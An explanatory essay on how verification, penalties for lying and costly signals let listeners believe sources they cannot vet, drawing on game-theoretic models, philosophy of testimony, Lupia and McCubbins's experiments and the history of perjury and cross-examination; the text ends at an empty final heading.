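# How Verification and Penalties for Lying Let People Trust Sources They Cannot Vet

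## Believing a source you cannot check yourself

Most of what people know about history, medicine, the law or yesterday's news comes from other people's reports, which philosophers call testimony. Economists and political scientists study much the same thing as strategic communication, in which a speaker has information and a listener must decide whether to act on what he tells her. Often she can judge neither his honesty nor his knowledge. In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argued that she may still have good reason to believe him if the setting makes lying unlikely to benefit him. They had voters, legislators and jurors in mind, but their reasoning applies more widely.

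Suppose a woman is buying a used electric bicycle from a man she has never met. He says he replaced the battery last year, which would make the bicycle worth about 100 dollars more. She cannot test the battery, knows nobody who knows him, and will probably never see him again.

A buyer who cannot check a bicycle herself could decide whether to believe the seller by judging his character, perhaps from his steady manner or a neighbour's recommendation. She could also consider what he would lose by lying, which requires no opinion of his character. For example, the website where he advertised might inspect some of the bicycles sold through it and fine sellers whose descriptions are false. *Hearing Voices* (Joseph, 1999), a review of Lupia and McCubbins's book, contrasts their approach with Aristotle's, which based persuasion on personal connection and the assessment of character. Lupia and McCubbins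 look instead to external forces, their term for features of the setting that change what a speaker gains or loses by lying. The ones they study are verification, penalties for lying, and costly effort that the listener can observe. On this account, jurors believe witnesses they have never met partly because lawyers cross-examine witnesses and the state can prosecute perjury.

### Cheap talk

Without the inspections and the fines, the seller's claims are cheap talk, meaning statements that take no effort to make, that nobody can check, and that carry no penalty if false. Cheap talk can still be informative. When a friend texts the name of the café where she is waiting, the text takes her no effort, but the recipient has good reason to believe it because both of them lose if he goes to the wrong place.

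Conflict of interest undermines trust in a source you cannot check. Suppose a man knows which of two roads leads to town and profits if a traveller takes the wrong one. If she believes him, he will name the wrong road. If she does the opposite of what he advises, he will name the right one. He can exploit any fixed rule she uses to interpret his words, so she ignores them and chooses as she would have without him. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare formalize this using equilibria, which are pairs of habits, one for speaking and one for listening, that neither side would gain by changing alone. With common interests, there is an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals everything. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, every equilibrium leaves both with what they would get from meaningless babble.

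Most speakers fall somewhere between the friend and the man at the crossroads. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a speaker who knows more than the listener and whose interests may differ from hers by some amount. They found that in equilibrium he reports, in effect, only the range in which the truth lies. An invented example shows why. A repair shop knows how many more years a customer's battery will last. The customer thinks any figure from 0 to 10 is equally likely, and she plans on the middle of whatever range she hears. The shop's owner does not want her estimate to be far off, but he would like it to be one year too low.

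Exact figures cannot work between these two. If she believed them, he would subtract a year, she would learn to add it back, and he would then subtract two. Two rough verdicts do work. Let "good" mean seven years or more and "poor" mean less, so that she plans on 8.5 years after the first and 3.5 after the second. If the battery has eight years left, he wants her to plan on seven, which is closer to 8.5 than to 3.5, so he tells her "good". If it has six years left, he wants her to plan on five, and "poor" gets her closer. Both verdicts are true, and he has no reason to change either. But once he wants her to be wrong by 2.5 years or more, even rough verdicts stop working and she learns nothing from him.

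Joseph notes that in Crawford and Sobel's model, nobody can deceive anybody in equilibrium when speakers face no penalty for lying and listeners cannot check their claims. A listener who understands her situation discounts the words, so they cannot mislead her. But honest speakers lose out. A bicycle seller who really did replace the battery cannot collect his extra 100 dollars, because a liar would have used the same words.

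### When a lie stops paying

In another standard case in economics, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, because anything they disclose can be verified. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this case and cheap talk as the two ends of a continuum. The bicycle seller on a website with spot checks falls between them, because he can lie but may be penalized for it.

How high must the price be? Let G be the difference to the speaker between a lie that the listener believes and the truth. Let p be the chance of a check that exposes the lie and removes the gain, and let F be the fine he pays if that happens. Set his payoff from telling the truth at zero. A lie then earns him G with probability 1 − p and costs him F with probability p, for an expected payoff of

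(1 − p)G − pF.

Lying does not pay when this is negative, that is, when

pF > (1 − p)G.

This inequality is the deterrence condition. For the bicycle, G = 100. If the website inspects one sale in ten and an inspection always reveals an old battery, then p = 0.1, the expected gain from lying is 90, and the expected fine is 0.1F, so F must exceed 900. If the website inspects half of all sales, the expected gain falls to 50 and F only has to exceed 100, one-ninth as much.

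The seller pays the fine only if somebody checks the statement and finds it false, so if p is zero, no fine is large enough. Inspection without a fine also fails in this model, because a seller who only forfeits the gain when caught still profits from lying on average unless inspection is certain. The model assumes that a seller who is caught loses the gain. If the seller instead keeps the buyer's 100 dollars, the condition becomes pF > G, and the required fines rise to 1,000 and 200 dollars.

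A fine also cannot exceed what the seller is able to pay. A seller with only 400 dollars cannot pay 900. He stays honest only if p is greater than G/(G + F). With G = 100 and F = 400, the website has to inspect more than a fifth of sales to deter him, even if the fine takes everything he has.

This analysis assumes that the speaker cares only about money and judges a risk by its average payoff. Many people dislike lying and would tell the truth even if the fine were much smaller or there were none. The condition is therefore a kind of worst-case test, which suits a listener who knows nothing about the speaker's character.

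She still has to know something about the setting. A fine deters sellers only if they know about it, and it gives buyers a reason to believe them only if the buyers know about it too. She needs only an upper bound on G and a lower bound on pF, not exact figures. The bicycle buyer can estimate G easily because the seller's gain is money she would lose. When a third party may be paying the speaker, she cannot put an upper bound on G, so the inequality is of little help to her.

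### A sincere speaker can still be wrong

The seller may believe that the battery is new because the previous owner told him so, and the previous owner may have lied. The threat of a fine can make the seller say what he believes, but that belief may still be wrong. A speaker who knows the answer to a yes-or-no question 60 percent of the time, and guesses otherwise, will be right 80 percent of the time however large the fine, unless he responds to it by finding out the answer or admitting that he doesn't know.

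A fine may encourage a seller to check his facts or discourage him, depending on what it punishes. Suppose the website fines sellers 1,000 dollars for each false description it finds, including honest mistakes, and has a 10 percent chance of finding each one. Each false statement then costs a seller 100 dollars on average. If looking for the battery's receipt would cut his chance of error from 20 percent to 5 percent, it would save him 15 dollars in expected fines, so he will look if doing so costs him less than that. If the website fines only proven lies, he no longer has this reason to look, and he may even prefer not to, because he can't be fined for an error he didn't know about.

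If honest mistakes are fined, a bystander who gains nothing by speaking would rather keep quiet than carry a 5 percent risk of error, and the listener loses an answer that would have been right nineteen times in twenty. Lupia and McCubbins treat knowledge and trustworthiness as separate requirements. As Joseph explains their account, a speaker persuades only if the listener thinks both that he has the information and that she can trust him to give it.

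### Does the listener need a reason at all?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the bicycle buyer needs a reason to believe what she is told. Hume, in *Of Miracles*, a chapter of his 1748 *Enquiry*, held that we believe testimony only because experience has shown us that reports usually match the facts. He thought experience has taught us to count on people having a fairly retentive memory, an inclination to truth, and a sensitivity to shame "when detected in a falsehood". Shame is a conditional penalty, since the liar feels it only if he is caught. It also depends on the speaker's nature, so it is partly a matter of what he is like and partly of what he stands to lose.

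Hume comes closer to the deterrence condition when he asks what would give us full assurance in witnesses to a miracle. He wants them to have sense and integrity, but also a great deal of reputation to lose, and he wants the events to be so public that a lie would unavoidably be exposed. In the notation above, F is large and p is close to one. His example of a place with a low p is Paphlagonia, where the false prophet Alexander began his career among people who, according to the satirist Lucian, would believe anything. Hume thinks the philosophers in Athens would have exposed him and spread their verdict across the Roman empire.

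Hume also doubted witnesses who apparently had nothing to gain by lying. Tacitus reports that the emperor Vespasian cured a blind man in Alexandria, and that eyewitnesses still affirmed it after Vespasian's family had lost the throne and could no longer reward them. Hume still considered the story a palpable falsehood. His test weighs the chance that the event happened against the chance that the witness would "either deceive or be deceived", and removing the motive to deceive does not make a witness less likely to be deceived. Hume also observes that a believer may know his story is false and persist in it for the sake of a holy cause, and it is hard to say what fine would outweigh that motive.

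The opposing view goes back at least to Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, it holds that we have a right to believe what people tell us unless we have a reason for doubt. Reid argued that God or nature has disposed people to tell the truth and to believe what they are told, with some sense of when a speaker should not be trusted. C. A. J. Coady objected to Hume that people have personally confirmed very little of what they believe on the word of others, so hardly any of those beliefs would be justified if they required such confirmation. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady considers testimony a source of knowledge much on a par with perception and memory. Ordinary practice seems to fit this view, since most people would not think a traveller careless for believing a stranger's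 directions to her hotel.

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls the presumptive right "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She concedes to Coady that nobody can establish from scratch that testimony in general is reliable, but she requires the listener to have evidence that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement. As a first approximation, she defines a speaker as trustworthy about a statement if it would be true were he to assert it. To know that, a listener must ordinarily know something about the speaker, and Fricker mentions both his circumstances and his character. A competent seller who faces a large enough fine for lying would seem to meet this first definition, whatever his morals.

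Reid's and Fricker's views differ less than they seem to where incentives matter most. Even on Reid's view, a listener loses the right to believe a speaker when she has grounds for doubt, and a 100-dollar motive to deceive her is surely such a ground. The stranger giving directions has no comparable motive. Followers of both Reid and Fricker would therefore want the bicycle buyer to have a further reason to believe the seller, and a known penalty for lying that outweighs the seller's gain could be one.

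Fricker's demand that listeners monitor speakers for trustworthiness has met an empirical objection. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* draws on the psychology of deception detection to argue that listeners who do this fare no better than those who trust blindly. *Against Credibility* (2012) likewise concludes that the requirement is untenable given how speakers and listeners actually interact. Other researchers dispute the evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If Michaelian is right, the result counts heavily against judging a seller by his manner and is, if anything, a reason to look at the setting instead. Asking whether the website inspects bicycles requires no skill at spotting liars, so the result seems to count much less against it.

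Experts are a harder case than bicycle sellers, since a layperson often cannot recognise a false statement even when somebody shows her the evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could justifiably prefer one of two experts who disagree, and lists five sources of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, including how well each answers the other;
- agreement from further experts;
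- appraisals of the two by other experts, including formal credentials;
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Penalties for lying fit most naturally under interests. Goldman uses interests mainly as grounds for suspicion: if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that one loses credibility. The deterrence condition reverses this inference, treating a reason not to lie as a reason to believe the source. But Goldman also warns that interests can distort sincere opinions. He cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. That gap could have arisen without anyone lying. A fine for lying deters people who know the truth and are tempted to say something else, so it would not deter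 a biased researcher who believes their own conclusions.

Goldman thinks a novice's best evidence about an expert may be the expert's track record, because novices can often verify a claim later even if they cannot do so when it is made. A layperson today cannot check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it was right. A novice who sees enough such predictions come true can infer that the person making them has expertise the novice lacks. Track records therefore provide evidence of a speaker's competence, which penalties alone do not. However, novices cannot always look them up. Goldman notes that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to find out how often each expert witness has been right before.

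Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it appears. Goldman uses probability theory to show that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if he is just as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. The same applies to checking in general, so an inspector who copies the seller's description onto his form has not verified anything.

### Trust and reliance

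A listener who believes a seller because the seller would be fined for lying does not, in one ordinary sense of the word, trust him. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argues that trusting someone means depending on their good will, and so accepting vulnerability to ill will that one does not expect. Merely relying on someone can rest on habit, fear or greed. In her example, somebody has poisoned the food in a shop. Customers who no longer trust one another may still rely on their fellow shoppers' fear of the new security guards, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. Kant's neighbours, who set their day by his regular habits, would have been disappointed but not betrayed if he had overslept.

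One could object from this that incentives produce only reliance, so an account built on them leaves out what people value in trusting each other. That is probably right about friendship or medical care, but it has less force against the bicycle buyer. She has to decide whether to believe a claim about a battery, so she needs the claim to be true, or likely enough to be true. The seller's good will would not settle that, since a kind seller may be wrong about his own battery. Baier herself allows that the two attitudes mix, and that a customer may count on the shopkeeper's love of profit while also trusting him not to want her harmed.

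Reliance covers less than trust does. Baier points out that the people we trust usually have some discretion over how to look after what we care about. A fine for false statements does not reduce the seller's discretion over what to mention. He can truthfully tell the buyer that the battery is new and say nothing about the crack in the frame.

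## Lupia and McCubbins's model and their coin-toss experiments

*Hearing Voices* begins with a 1996 *Washington Post* poll in which 6 percent of Americans could name the Chief Justice and 60 percent could name the Vice President. These figures worry some observers of democracy but not others. Lupia and McCubbins thought the worried observers were mistaken about what people need to know. In *The Democratic Dilemma*, they ask whether people who lack details can still make a reasoned choice, meaning the choice they would have made with better information.

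Lupia and McCubbins compare voters to drivers, who can cross a junction safely by looking at the traffic light, without knowing where the other cars are heading. According to Wikisum, an archive of anonymous graduate students' reading notes, they conclude that limited information prevents a reasoned choice only when people face a complicated junction and have no working light. Lupia adds in his 2004 lecture slides, *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, that competence always relates to a particular task. A voter who has never heard of the Chief Justice may still vote on a ballot measure the same way she would after a month of study.

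Lupia already had some evidence that this happens. California's 1988 ballot had five competing initiatives on insurance reform. Rates were high and rising quickly, the legislature was in stalemate, and the campaigns spent more than 80 million dollars. In a 1994 study, Lupia used an exit poll to compare well-informed voters with two groups who knew little about the initiatives, one of which knew the insurance industry's position. Voters who knew that position were more likely to vote in line with their own economic objectives. For instance, a driver who wanted cheaper insurance could oppose whatever the insurers supported.

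An exit poll cannot show that knowing the endorsement caused the better votes, because the voters who noticed it may also have been more interested in politics or better at working out their interests. It also doesn't explain when such shortcuts are safe. The insurers' interests were unusually obvious, but with most speakers, the listener has to decide whom to believe before she can learn anything. Lupia and McCubbins built their model to explain how she decides.

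### The model without external forces

A listener chooses between two options, x and y. Option y is the safe one and gives her a payoff of zero. Option x gives her a gain if it is better than y and a loss if it is worse. Before she chooses, a speaker tells her that x is "better" or "worse", and he may lie. Her choice affects his payoff as well as hers. She is uncertain about three things, and the model gives each a probability:

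- b is the probability that x is better for her than y;
- c is the probability that she and the speaker have common interests;
- k is the probability that the speaker knows whether x is better.

Suppose she believes whatever she hears. A speaker who knows the answer then tells the truth if they have common interests and lies if their interests conflict. A speaker who does not know the answer says whatever he thinks will lead her to the choice he prefers, but his words carry no information about x.

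The arithmetic is easiest when b is one half and she would lose as much from a wrong choice of x as she would gain from a right one. A knowledgeable speaker's statement is then true with probability c, and an ignorant speaker's statement is true half of the time. Overall, the statement is true with probability

kc + (1 − k)/2 = ½ + k(c − ½).

His advice is better than a coin toss only if c is above one half and k is above zero. If c is 0.8 and k is 0.5, he will be right 65 percent of the time, so she does better by following him. If c is 0.4, he will be right less than half of the time for any k above zero. His advice gets worse as k rises, because a speaker whose interests conflict with hers has to know the truth to lie reliably.

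Lupia proves that both requirements hold for any value of b and any stakes. They are necessary but not always sufficient. Take a speaker who certainly knows the answer. The listener will act on both of his possible statements only if

(1 − c)/c ≤ R ≤ c/(1 − c).

R measures how favourable x looked to her before he spoke. It is b times her possible gain from x, divided by (1 − b) times her possible loss. When c is below one half, the left side is larger than the right, so no value of R satisfies the condition. When c is above one half, R must still fall between the two limits. If she is 80 percent sure at first that x is better and the stakes are equal, R is 4 and c must be at least 0.8. If c is only 0.7 and the speaker says "worse", her estimate falls to 63 percent and she still chooses x. Someone with a firm opinion will therefore change her choice only if she is quite sure about the speaker's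 interests.

A listener with a c of 0.4 cannot gain by doing the opposite of what she hears, because a speaker who expects this will reverse what he says. The traveller at the crossroads faced the same problem. Lupia excludes such reversals and considers only equilibria in which words keep their ordinary meanings.

The speaker in Lupia and McCubbins's model can deceive the listener, because she knows only the probability, c, that he shares her interests. If c is 0.8 and he knows the answer, she is right to believe him, but he will mislead her one time in five. The speaker in Crawford and Sobel's model cannot deceive the listener, because she knows exactly how far his interests differ from hers.

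### Adding penalties, verification and effort

Lupia and McCubbins then add three external forces. The speaker may face a penalty for making a false statement. The statement may be subject to verification, which in the model means that, with probability v, the listener hears the true statement instead of what the speaker said. The speaker may also face a cost for saying anything at all.

The first example concerns the penalty for lying. A listener puts c, the probability that the speaker shares her interests, at 0.4, and the speaker is certain to know the answer. If his interests conflict with hers, he earns one dollar when she chooses wrongly and nothing when she chooses correctly. Without external forces, his statements are true 40 percent of the time, so she should ignore them.

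Now suppose that each false statement costs the speaker two dollars. A lie that the listener believes leaves him one dollar worse off than the truth would, so even a speaker with conflicting interests tells the truth. A speaker with common interests never had a reason to lie. The listener can therefore believe either kind, and her estimate of c no longer matters. The speaker's knowledge still matters, because his statement is correct with probability (1 + k)/2, which is no better than a guess when k is zero.

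With a penalty of 50 cents, she cannot always believe the speaker or always ignore him in equilibrium. If she always believed him, a conflicting speaker would lie and net 50 cents. If she never believed him, a lie would cost him 50 cents and gain him nothing, so he would tell the truth, and she would be wrong to ignore it. In equilibrium, she acts on his word half of the time, and a conflicting speaker lies five times out of six. Exactly half of the statements she hears are then true. The small penalty makes a conflicting speaker slightly more honest, but she chooses no better than she would alone.

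Verification works differently, because it can protect her without changing what the speaker says. If he knows the answer and b is one half, the statement that reaches her is true with probability

v + (1 − v)c.

With c at 0.4, this exceeds one half when v is above one sixth. Even if she were certain that his interests conflicted with hers, a v above one half would be enough. He still lies in both cases, because all he loses from a check is the chance to deceive her. By the same definition, verification also corrects a speaker who is honestly mistaken, so unlike a penalty, it can make up for missing knowledge as well as bad motives.

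The two forces also strengthen each other. If v is three quarters, a lie goes undetected one time in four and is worth 25 cents on average, so a penalty above 25 cents will deter it if the speaker pays for every lie. If he pays only when a check catches him, the deterrence condition applies, and the penalty has to be above about 33 cents.

Costly effort is the least dependable of the three. A speaker who pays two dollars to be heard shows that the listener's choice is worth at least two dollars to him, but not which choice he wants. Suppose a speaker with common interests stands to gain five dollars from her decision, while one with conflicting interests stands to gain only one. Only the first would pay a two-dollar fee, so the listener could believe anyone who spoke. If the gains were reversed, only speakers with a reason to lie would pay. Effort therefore helps the listener only when she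 has some idea of what each kind of speaker has at stake.

Lupia and McCubbins say that external forces can substitute for a speaker's character, meaning that the stronger the forces are, the less confident the listener needs to be that the speaker shares her interests. In this example, a penalty above one dollar has the same effect as raising c from 0.4 to 1.

### From persuasion to reasoned choice

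Lupia and McCubbins define persuasion as one person's successful attempt to change another's beliefs, so a swindler who deceives his victim has persuaded him. They distinguish three possible results of listening to somebody: enlightenment and deception, which both require persuasion, and no learning at all.

Whether a speaker persuades a listener depends on how she perceives him. According to *Hearing Voices*, Lupia and McCubbins hold that he can persuade her without actually knowing anything or sharing her interests, and that he may fail to persuade her even if he does both. Her perception of forces such as verification and penalties for lying must matter in the same way. If she believes in a two-dollar penalty that nobody collects, a speaker whose interests conflict with hers can deceive her more easily than if she had never heard of it. If the penalty is real but she does not know about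 it, he tells her the truth and she ignores him.

For persuasion to produce a reasoned choice, the listener's beliefs about the speaker and his situation must be accurate enough, unless she already knew enough to choose well without him. The speaker must also know something she does not, because being sincere does not make him right.

Lupia and McCubbins apply the same reasoning to the cues that voters use. They argue that a speaker's reputation, party or ideology helps a listener only if she can learn something from it about his knowledge or interests. The Wikisum notes mention their example of President Ford, who showed that he did not know how to eat a tamale. This hurt him only among voters who knew how to eat one and who thought that a man ignorant of Latino culture would neglect Latino concerns. Other voters had no reason to infer anything from it.

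Institutions can therefore help by letting people see what speakers know and want, as well as by punishing liars. Lupia and McCubbins criticise California's term limits for state legislators because fewer incumbents run, which leaves voters with less of a public record to go on. Lupia's slides recommend circulating endorsements and making political money easier to trace. Both would help voters estimate c without penalising anyone.

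### The coin-toss experiments

Lupia and McCubbins tested the model on undergraduates at their own university, usually two at a time. One student, the listener, predicted a coin toss that she had not seen, and according to Lupia she earned one dollar for each correct prediction. The other, the speaker, told her "heads" or "tails". He earned money when she was right in some trials and when she was wrong in others.

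The coin fixed b at one half. Hidden rolls of a die determined the speaker's interests and whether he knew how the coin had landed, which let the experimenters control c and k. Suppose he earns money when the listener guesses correctly if the die shows one to four, and when she guesses wrong if it shows five or six. Then c is two thirds. If a second roll gives him an even chance of seeing the coin, k is one half, and his statements should be right about 58 percent of the time.

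The first trials provided benchmarks. In one condition, the listener knew how the coin had landed and should always have been right. In another, she had no advice and should have been right half the time. Advice should therefore leave her accuracy between 50 and 100 percent unless it misleads her. In a third condition, she heard from a speaker who profited when she was right, and in a fourth, from a speaker who profited when she was wrong. The model predicts that she will follow the first speaker and ignore the second.

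In selected later trials the experimenters introduced a penalty for lying, verification or costly effort. The speaker has persuaded the listener if she predicts the side he named, and she has made a reasoned choice if her prediction is correct. Lupia and McCubbins expected high rates of both when the penalty or the chance of verification was large enough, and neither otherwise. They also examined trials in which the model predicts persuasion without reasoned choice. That could happen, for example, when the listener is likely to get a friendly speaker but the die has given her a hostile one. These trials matter because a theory that people simply become more sensible when money is at stake would not predict that outcome.

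The results supported the model. According to the Wikisum notes, the experiments confirmed all of the hypotheses, "at least in this experimental setting", and Joseph describes the amount of data supporting the theory as tremendous. This support comes from differences in behaviour between conditions, so some students may still have lied when the truth would have paid them better, or believed a speaker they should have ignored.

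Lupia and McCubbins ran a separate set of experiments with a third player, an agent to whom the listener could delegate a decision. Voters are in a similar position when they elect representatives whose work they cannot follow and rely on journalists or interest groups to report on it. McCubbins and Cheryl Boudreau later ran experiments in which the listener heard two competing experts.

Joseph points out that the coin-toss experiments do not directly address voters or jurors. They were designed to reproduce the model's assumptions, and their main value is in showing that people respond to incentives roughly as the model predicts. The experimenter was a checker with no stake in the outcome and always collected the penalty. The students could also learn about the incentives from the experimenter, whereas the bicycle buyer has to find out for herself whether the website inspects anything. The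 experiments are therefore good evidence that a known and sufficient penalty makes strangers believable, but much weaker evidence that people outside a laboratory will notice such a penalty or judge its size correctly.

### Two talk show hosts and a question about prisons

The coin-toss students had no prior opinions about the speaker. To see how such opinions affect persuasion, Lupia and McCubbins also ran an experiment in a telephone survey of 1,464 people. Interviewers asked whether spending money to build prisons was a good or a bad idea. A fifth of the respondents heard only the question. The others first heard that a talk show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed the spending. Each of these four versions went to a fifth of the respondents. The survey also asked how much respondents thought the host knew about the likely effects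 of the spending and how often they agreed with him on political issues.

The more knowledgeable and trustworthy respondents thought the host was, the more likely they were to adopt his view. Some who considered him knowledgeable but disagreed with him came to oppose the prisons because they heard that he favoured them.

That last result seems to contradict the model, in which doing the opposite of what a hostile speaker says does not work, but here the speaker is addressing someone else. Lupia and McCubbins note that a Democrat can learn from listening to Limbaugh talk to Republicans, because he has every reason to be honest with them and is not choosing his words to mislead her. The California voters who knew where the insurance industry stood may have learned from it in the same way.

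The survey used ordinary citizens and a real issue, but it is weaker than the coin tosses in one respect, because the researchers could randomly assign the hosts and their positions but not people's opinions of the hosts. Lupia's slides list the question about prisons before the questions about the host's knowledge and views. If interviewers asked them in that order, some respondents may have said they usually agreed with Limbaugh because they had just agreed with him about prisons.

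### Decisions the model leaves out

The listener in the model always chooses between two options. *Hearing Voices* objects that many important decisions are not binary, and cites *Anderson v. W.R. Grace & Co.*, a lawsuit over contaminated drinking water. The jurors had to answer four complicated questions, including when particular chemicals had begun to contaminate two wells. They said they could not determine many of the dates, and for one question they gave a date at random. In a case like this, knowing which witness to believe is not enough, because perhaps no single witness offers the whole answer. Lupia grants something similar in his slides, where he lists greater complexity as one of the things that raise the requirements for a competent choice.

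Joseph's other objection is about how learning this way affects society. Imagine that a voter would support the same candidate whether she read several weeks of campaign coverage or just one newspaper's endorsement. She is better off reading the endorsement because it takes much less time. But if she had read the coverage, she might have had more to offer other people when they discussed the election, and she might have changed her mind about what she wanted. The model takes her interests as given, so it leaves out both losses. She still isn't wrong to believe the endorsement. Lupia and McCubbins also reply to enthusiasts for deliberation that putting citizens in a room together does not guarantee that the best-informed will prevail.

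A more practical problem is that there may be too much to verify. Suppose fact-checkers can examine 100 statements a week. If speakers make 400, v is 0.25, and a listener who puts c at 0.4 should believe what she hears, since v is above one sixth. If speakers make 1,000, v falls to 0.1 and she should ignore every statement, including the honest ones. Someone could therefore stop her from learning by adding more statements, without persuading her of anything.

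The model also makes the optimistic assumption that the truth replaces a false statement before she hears it. A published correction usually comes later. In the epilogue to his slides, Lupia argues that information can improve a decision only if the person notices it, remembers it, and is influenced by it at the moment of choice. A correction that fails at any of these steps leaves her with the false statement, even though somebody has checked the statement.

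## Sworn witnesses in court

In a trial, lawyers question each witness in front of the jurors before the jurors decide anything, so the check comes earlier than a published correction usually does. In other respects, jurors are about as badly placed as the bicycle buyer, and the two sides' witnesses often contradict each other.

How much jurors need to worry that a witness is lying depends on what the witness has at stake. In *Truth-Bonding and Other Truth-Revealing Mechanisms for Courts*, Cooter and Emons (2000) imagine a pedestrian who sees two strangers' cars collide and later testifies about whether the light was red. She gains nothing from either answer, so G, the speaker's gain from a lie that the listener believes, is zero. They also imagine a mother who testifies in a paternity suit that the richer of two men is her child's father. She may gain a great deal by lying, so the court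 needs some reason to believe her.

### What the oath and the other rules do

For a witness who believes that God punishes false oaths, the oath meets the deterrence condition without any help from the court. Such a witness expects God to see every lie and knows that the penalty may be damnation. Fisher argues in *The jury's rise as lie detector* that criminal courts long based their legitimacy on this supposed power of the oath. They presumed that sworn evidence was true, and they avoided letting two people swear to contradictory stories because that would show that one of the oaths had failed. Until about 1700, a person accused of a felony could not call sworn witnesses.

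The oath has less effect on a witness who does not believe that God punishes those who lie under oath. For him, it mainly marks the statements for which the state may punish him if he lies. The jurors watch him take the oath, so they know he risks that punishment.

Perjury law adds a punishment for witnesses who are caught lying. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, a witness commits perjury if, under oath in an official proceeding, he makes a false statement that matters to the case and that he does not believe. Cooter and Emons point out that American courts read the statement narrowly. A driver who braked only after the collision but testifies "I braked at the junction" has misled the jurors without saying anything false. To make him risk a perjury charge, a lawyer would have to ask him exactly when he braked.

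Cross-examination, in which the opposing side's lawyer questions the witness, makes a lie more likely to be exposed. The lawyer looks for contradictions within the story, or between the story and other evidence. Jurors also get some idea of how likely a lie was to be exposed, because they can see how searching the questions are, whereas the bicycle buyer never sees the website's inspectors at work.

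Publicity makes a witness's lie more likely to be exposed and does more damage to his reputation if it is. If a driver testifies about something he claims to have seen, someone who reads about the trial may come forward to say that he was in another town that day. If that is true, more people will think less of the driver than if he had lied in a closed courtroom.

The hearsay rule generally keeps jurors from hearing statements that people made outside court. Suppose the pedestrian never testifies, but a friend tells the court that she told him the light was red. A lawyer can test whether the friend remembers her words correctly but not whether she was looking at the light, and she risked no perjury charge when she spoke to her friend. The rule lets jurors assume that most of what they hear comes from people who have taken the oath and faced questions, though it does not change what the pedestrian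 stood to gain or lose. It also excludes some true statements, probably including hers.

### From excluding interested witnesses to testing them

For about two centuries before 1850, courts in England and America refused to hear witnesses who had a stake in the case. Abraham and White explain in *The Transformation of the Civil Trial and the Emergence of American Tort Law* that neither the plaintiff nor the defendant could testify in a civil suit. The English ban also covered their spouses and anyone who stood to gain or lose even a little money, according to Schneider's *Engines of Truth* (2015). Jeffrey Gilbert, who wrote an influential eighteenth-century treatise on evidence, said the law excluded such people "to prevent their sliding into Perjury".

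In effect, the courts tried to admit only witnesses whose G was close to zero, so that even a small penalty would be enough to deter lying. But the people with the most to gain were often the ones who knew what had happened. If a machine injured a worker while he was alone, he was not allowed to testify about it, and there was no other witness. Abraham and White think this is one reason why few people sued over accidental injuries at the time.

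The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted to abolish rules that barred witnesses with a stake in the case. He thought courts should hear these witnesses, examine them, and judge their stories by common sense. In *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827), he argued that courts should exclude evidence only when the delay and expense of obtaining it would probably outweigh its value. That principle also makes the hearsay rule suspect.

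He did not think that this would make them honest. In Schneider's summary, Bentham named four things that might restrain a liar: the discomfort of lying, other people's disapproval, legal punishment, and fear of God. He considered none of them effective in the courts of his day. His list of securities for trustworthy testimony included:

- punishment, which he put first;
- infamy;
- an oath or some other ceremony;
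- interrogation;
- oral testimony;
- a written record;
- publicity;
- counterevidence;
- investigation.

Punishment and infamy make exposure worse for a lying witness, and interrogation, counterevidence and investigation make it more likely. A written record also makes exposure more likely, because a witness cannot later deny what he said. The full title of Bentham's *Swear not at all* (1817) calls the ceremony of an oath needless and mischievous. Bentham proposed renaming perjury "mendacity" so that the offence would no longer depend on an oath, and he wanted the punishment to match the lie's harm. The deterrence condition gives a different rule, because a lie that does little harm may still be very profitable or very hard to detect.

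Parliament lifted the English bans in stages. An act of 1843 allowed testimony from people who had an interest in the outcome but were not parties to the case. In 1846 Parliament set up the County Courts, where parties could testify, and in 1851 it let them testify in civil cases generally. Defendants in English criminal trials could not testify on oath until 1898. American jurisdictions mostly lifted their bans after 1850, some not until late in the century.

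Henry Brougham, a leading supporter of the 1851 act, argued that the ban did not even prevent perjury. A party who could not testify might get a friend or an employee to lie for him, and many people thought it less wicked to lie for someone else than for oneself. Brougham also expected lying parties to be easier to catch, because their longer stories gave the cross-examiner more to work with. He cited the County Court judges as evidence that hearing the parties had not encouraged perjury. Schneider finds that he read their answers selectively. The judges supported the reform, but one wrote that the amount of perjury in his kind of court was "very great".

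Besides relying on cross-examination, Parliament made perjury easier to prosecute. A second act of 1851 let more judges order prosecutions and helped private prosecutors with their expenses. There were three times as many perjury prosecutions and convictions in 1852 as in 1850. Some judges kept both parties in court until the verdict and then sent the loser to be tried for perjury.

Punishments for perjury could be harsh. In 1850 a teenager named Charles Allen testified that a friend's carriage had never hit a pony-chaise, in a dispute over two pounds and eighteen shillings in damage. The judge did not believe him, a jury convicted him of perjury, and he was sentenced to seven years' transportation.

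This enthusiasm did not last. England had no public prosecutor until 1879, so private individuals brought most charges, and many of them wanted revenge for losing a case. Others hoped to undo a criminal conviction by discrediting the witnesses, because there was no court of criminal appeal. After a dispute over a will in 1865, juries convicted first one claimant and then the other of perjury, although the *Law Times* said they certainly could not both be guilty. Judges also lost patience with weak cases, and in 1852 they ended nearly a quarter of perjury trials by directing the verdict.

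By the end of the century, courts relied mainly on cross-examination. In 1904 the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth." Schneider attributes its success largely to the professional interests of barristers, who had come to regard it as their special art. Its success is therefore weak evidence that it worked better than the alternatives.

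### How large the penalty would have to be

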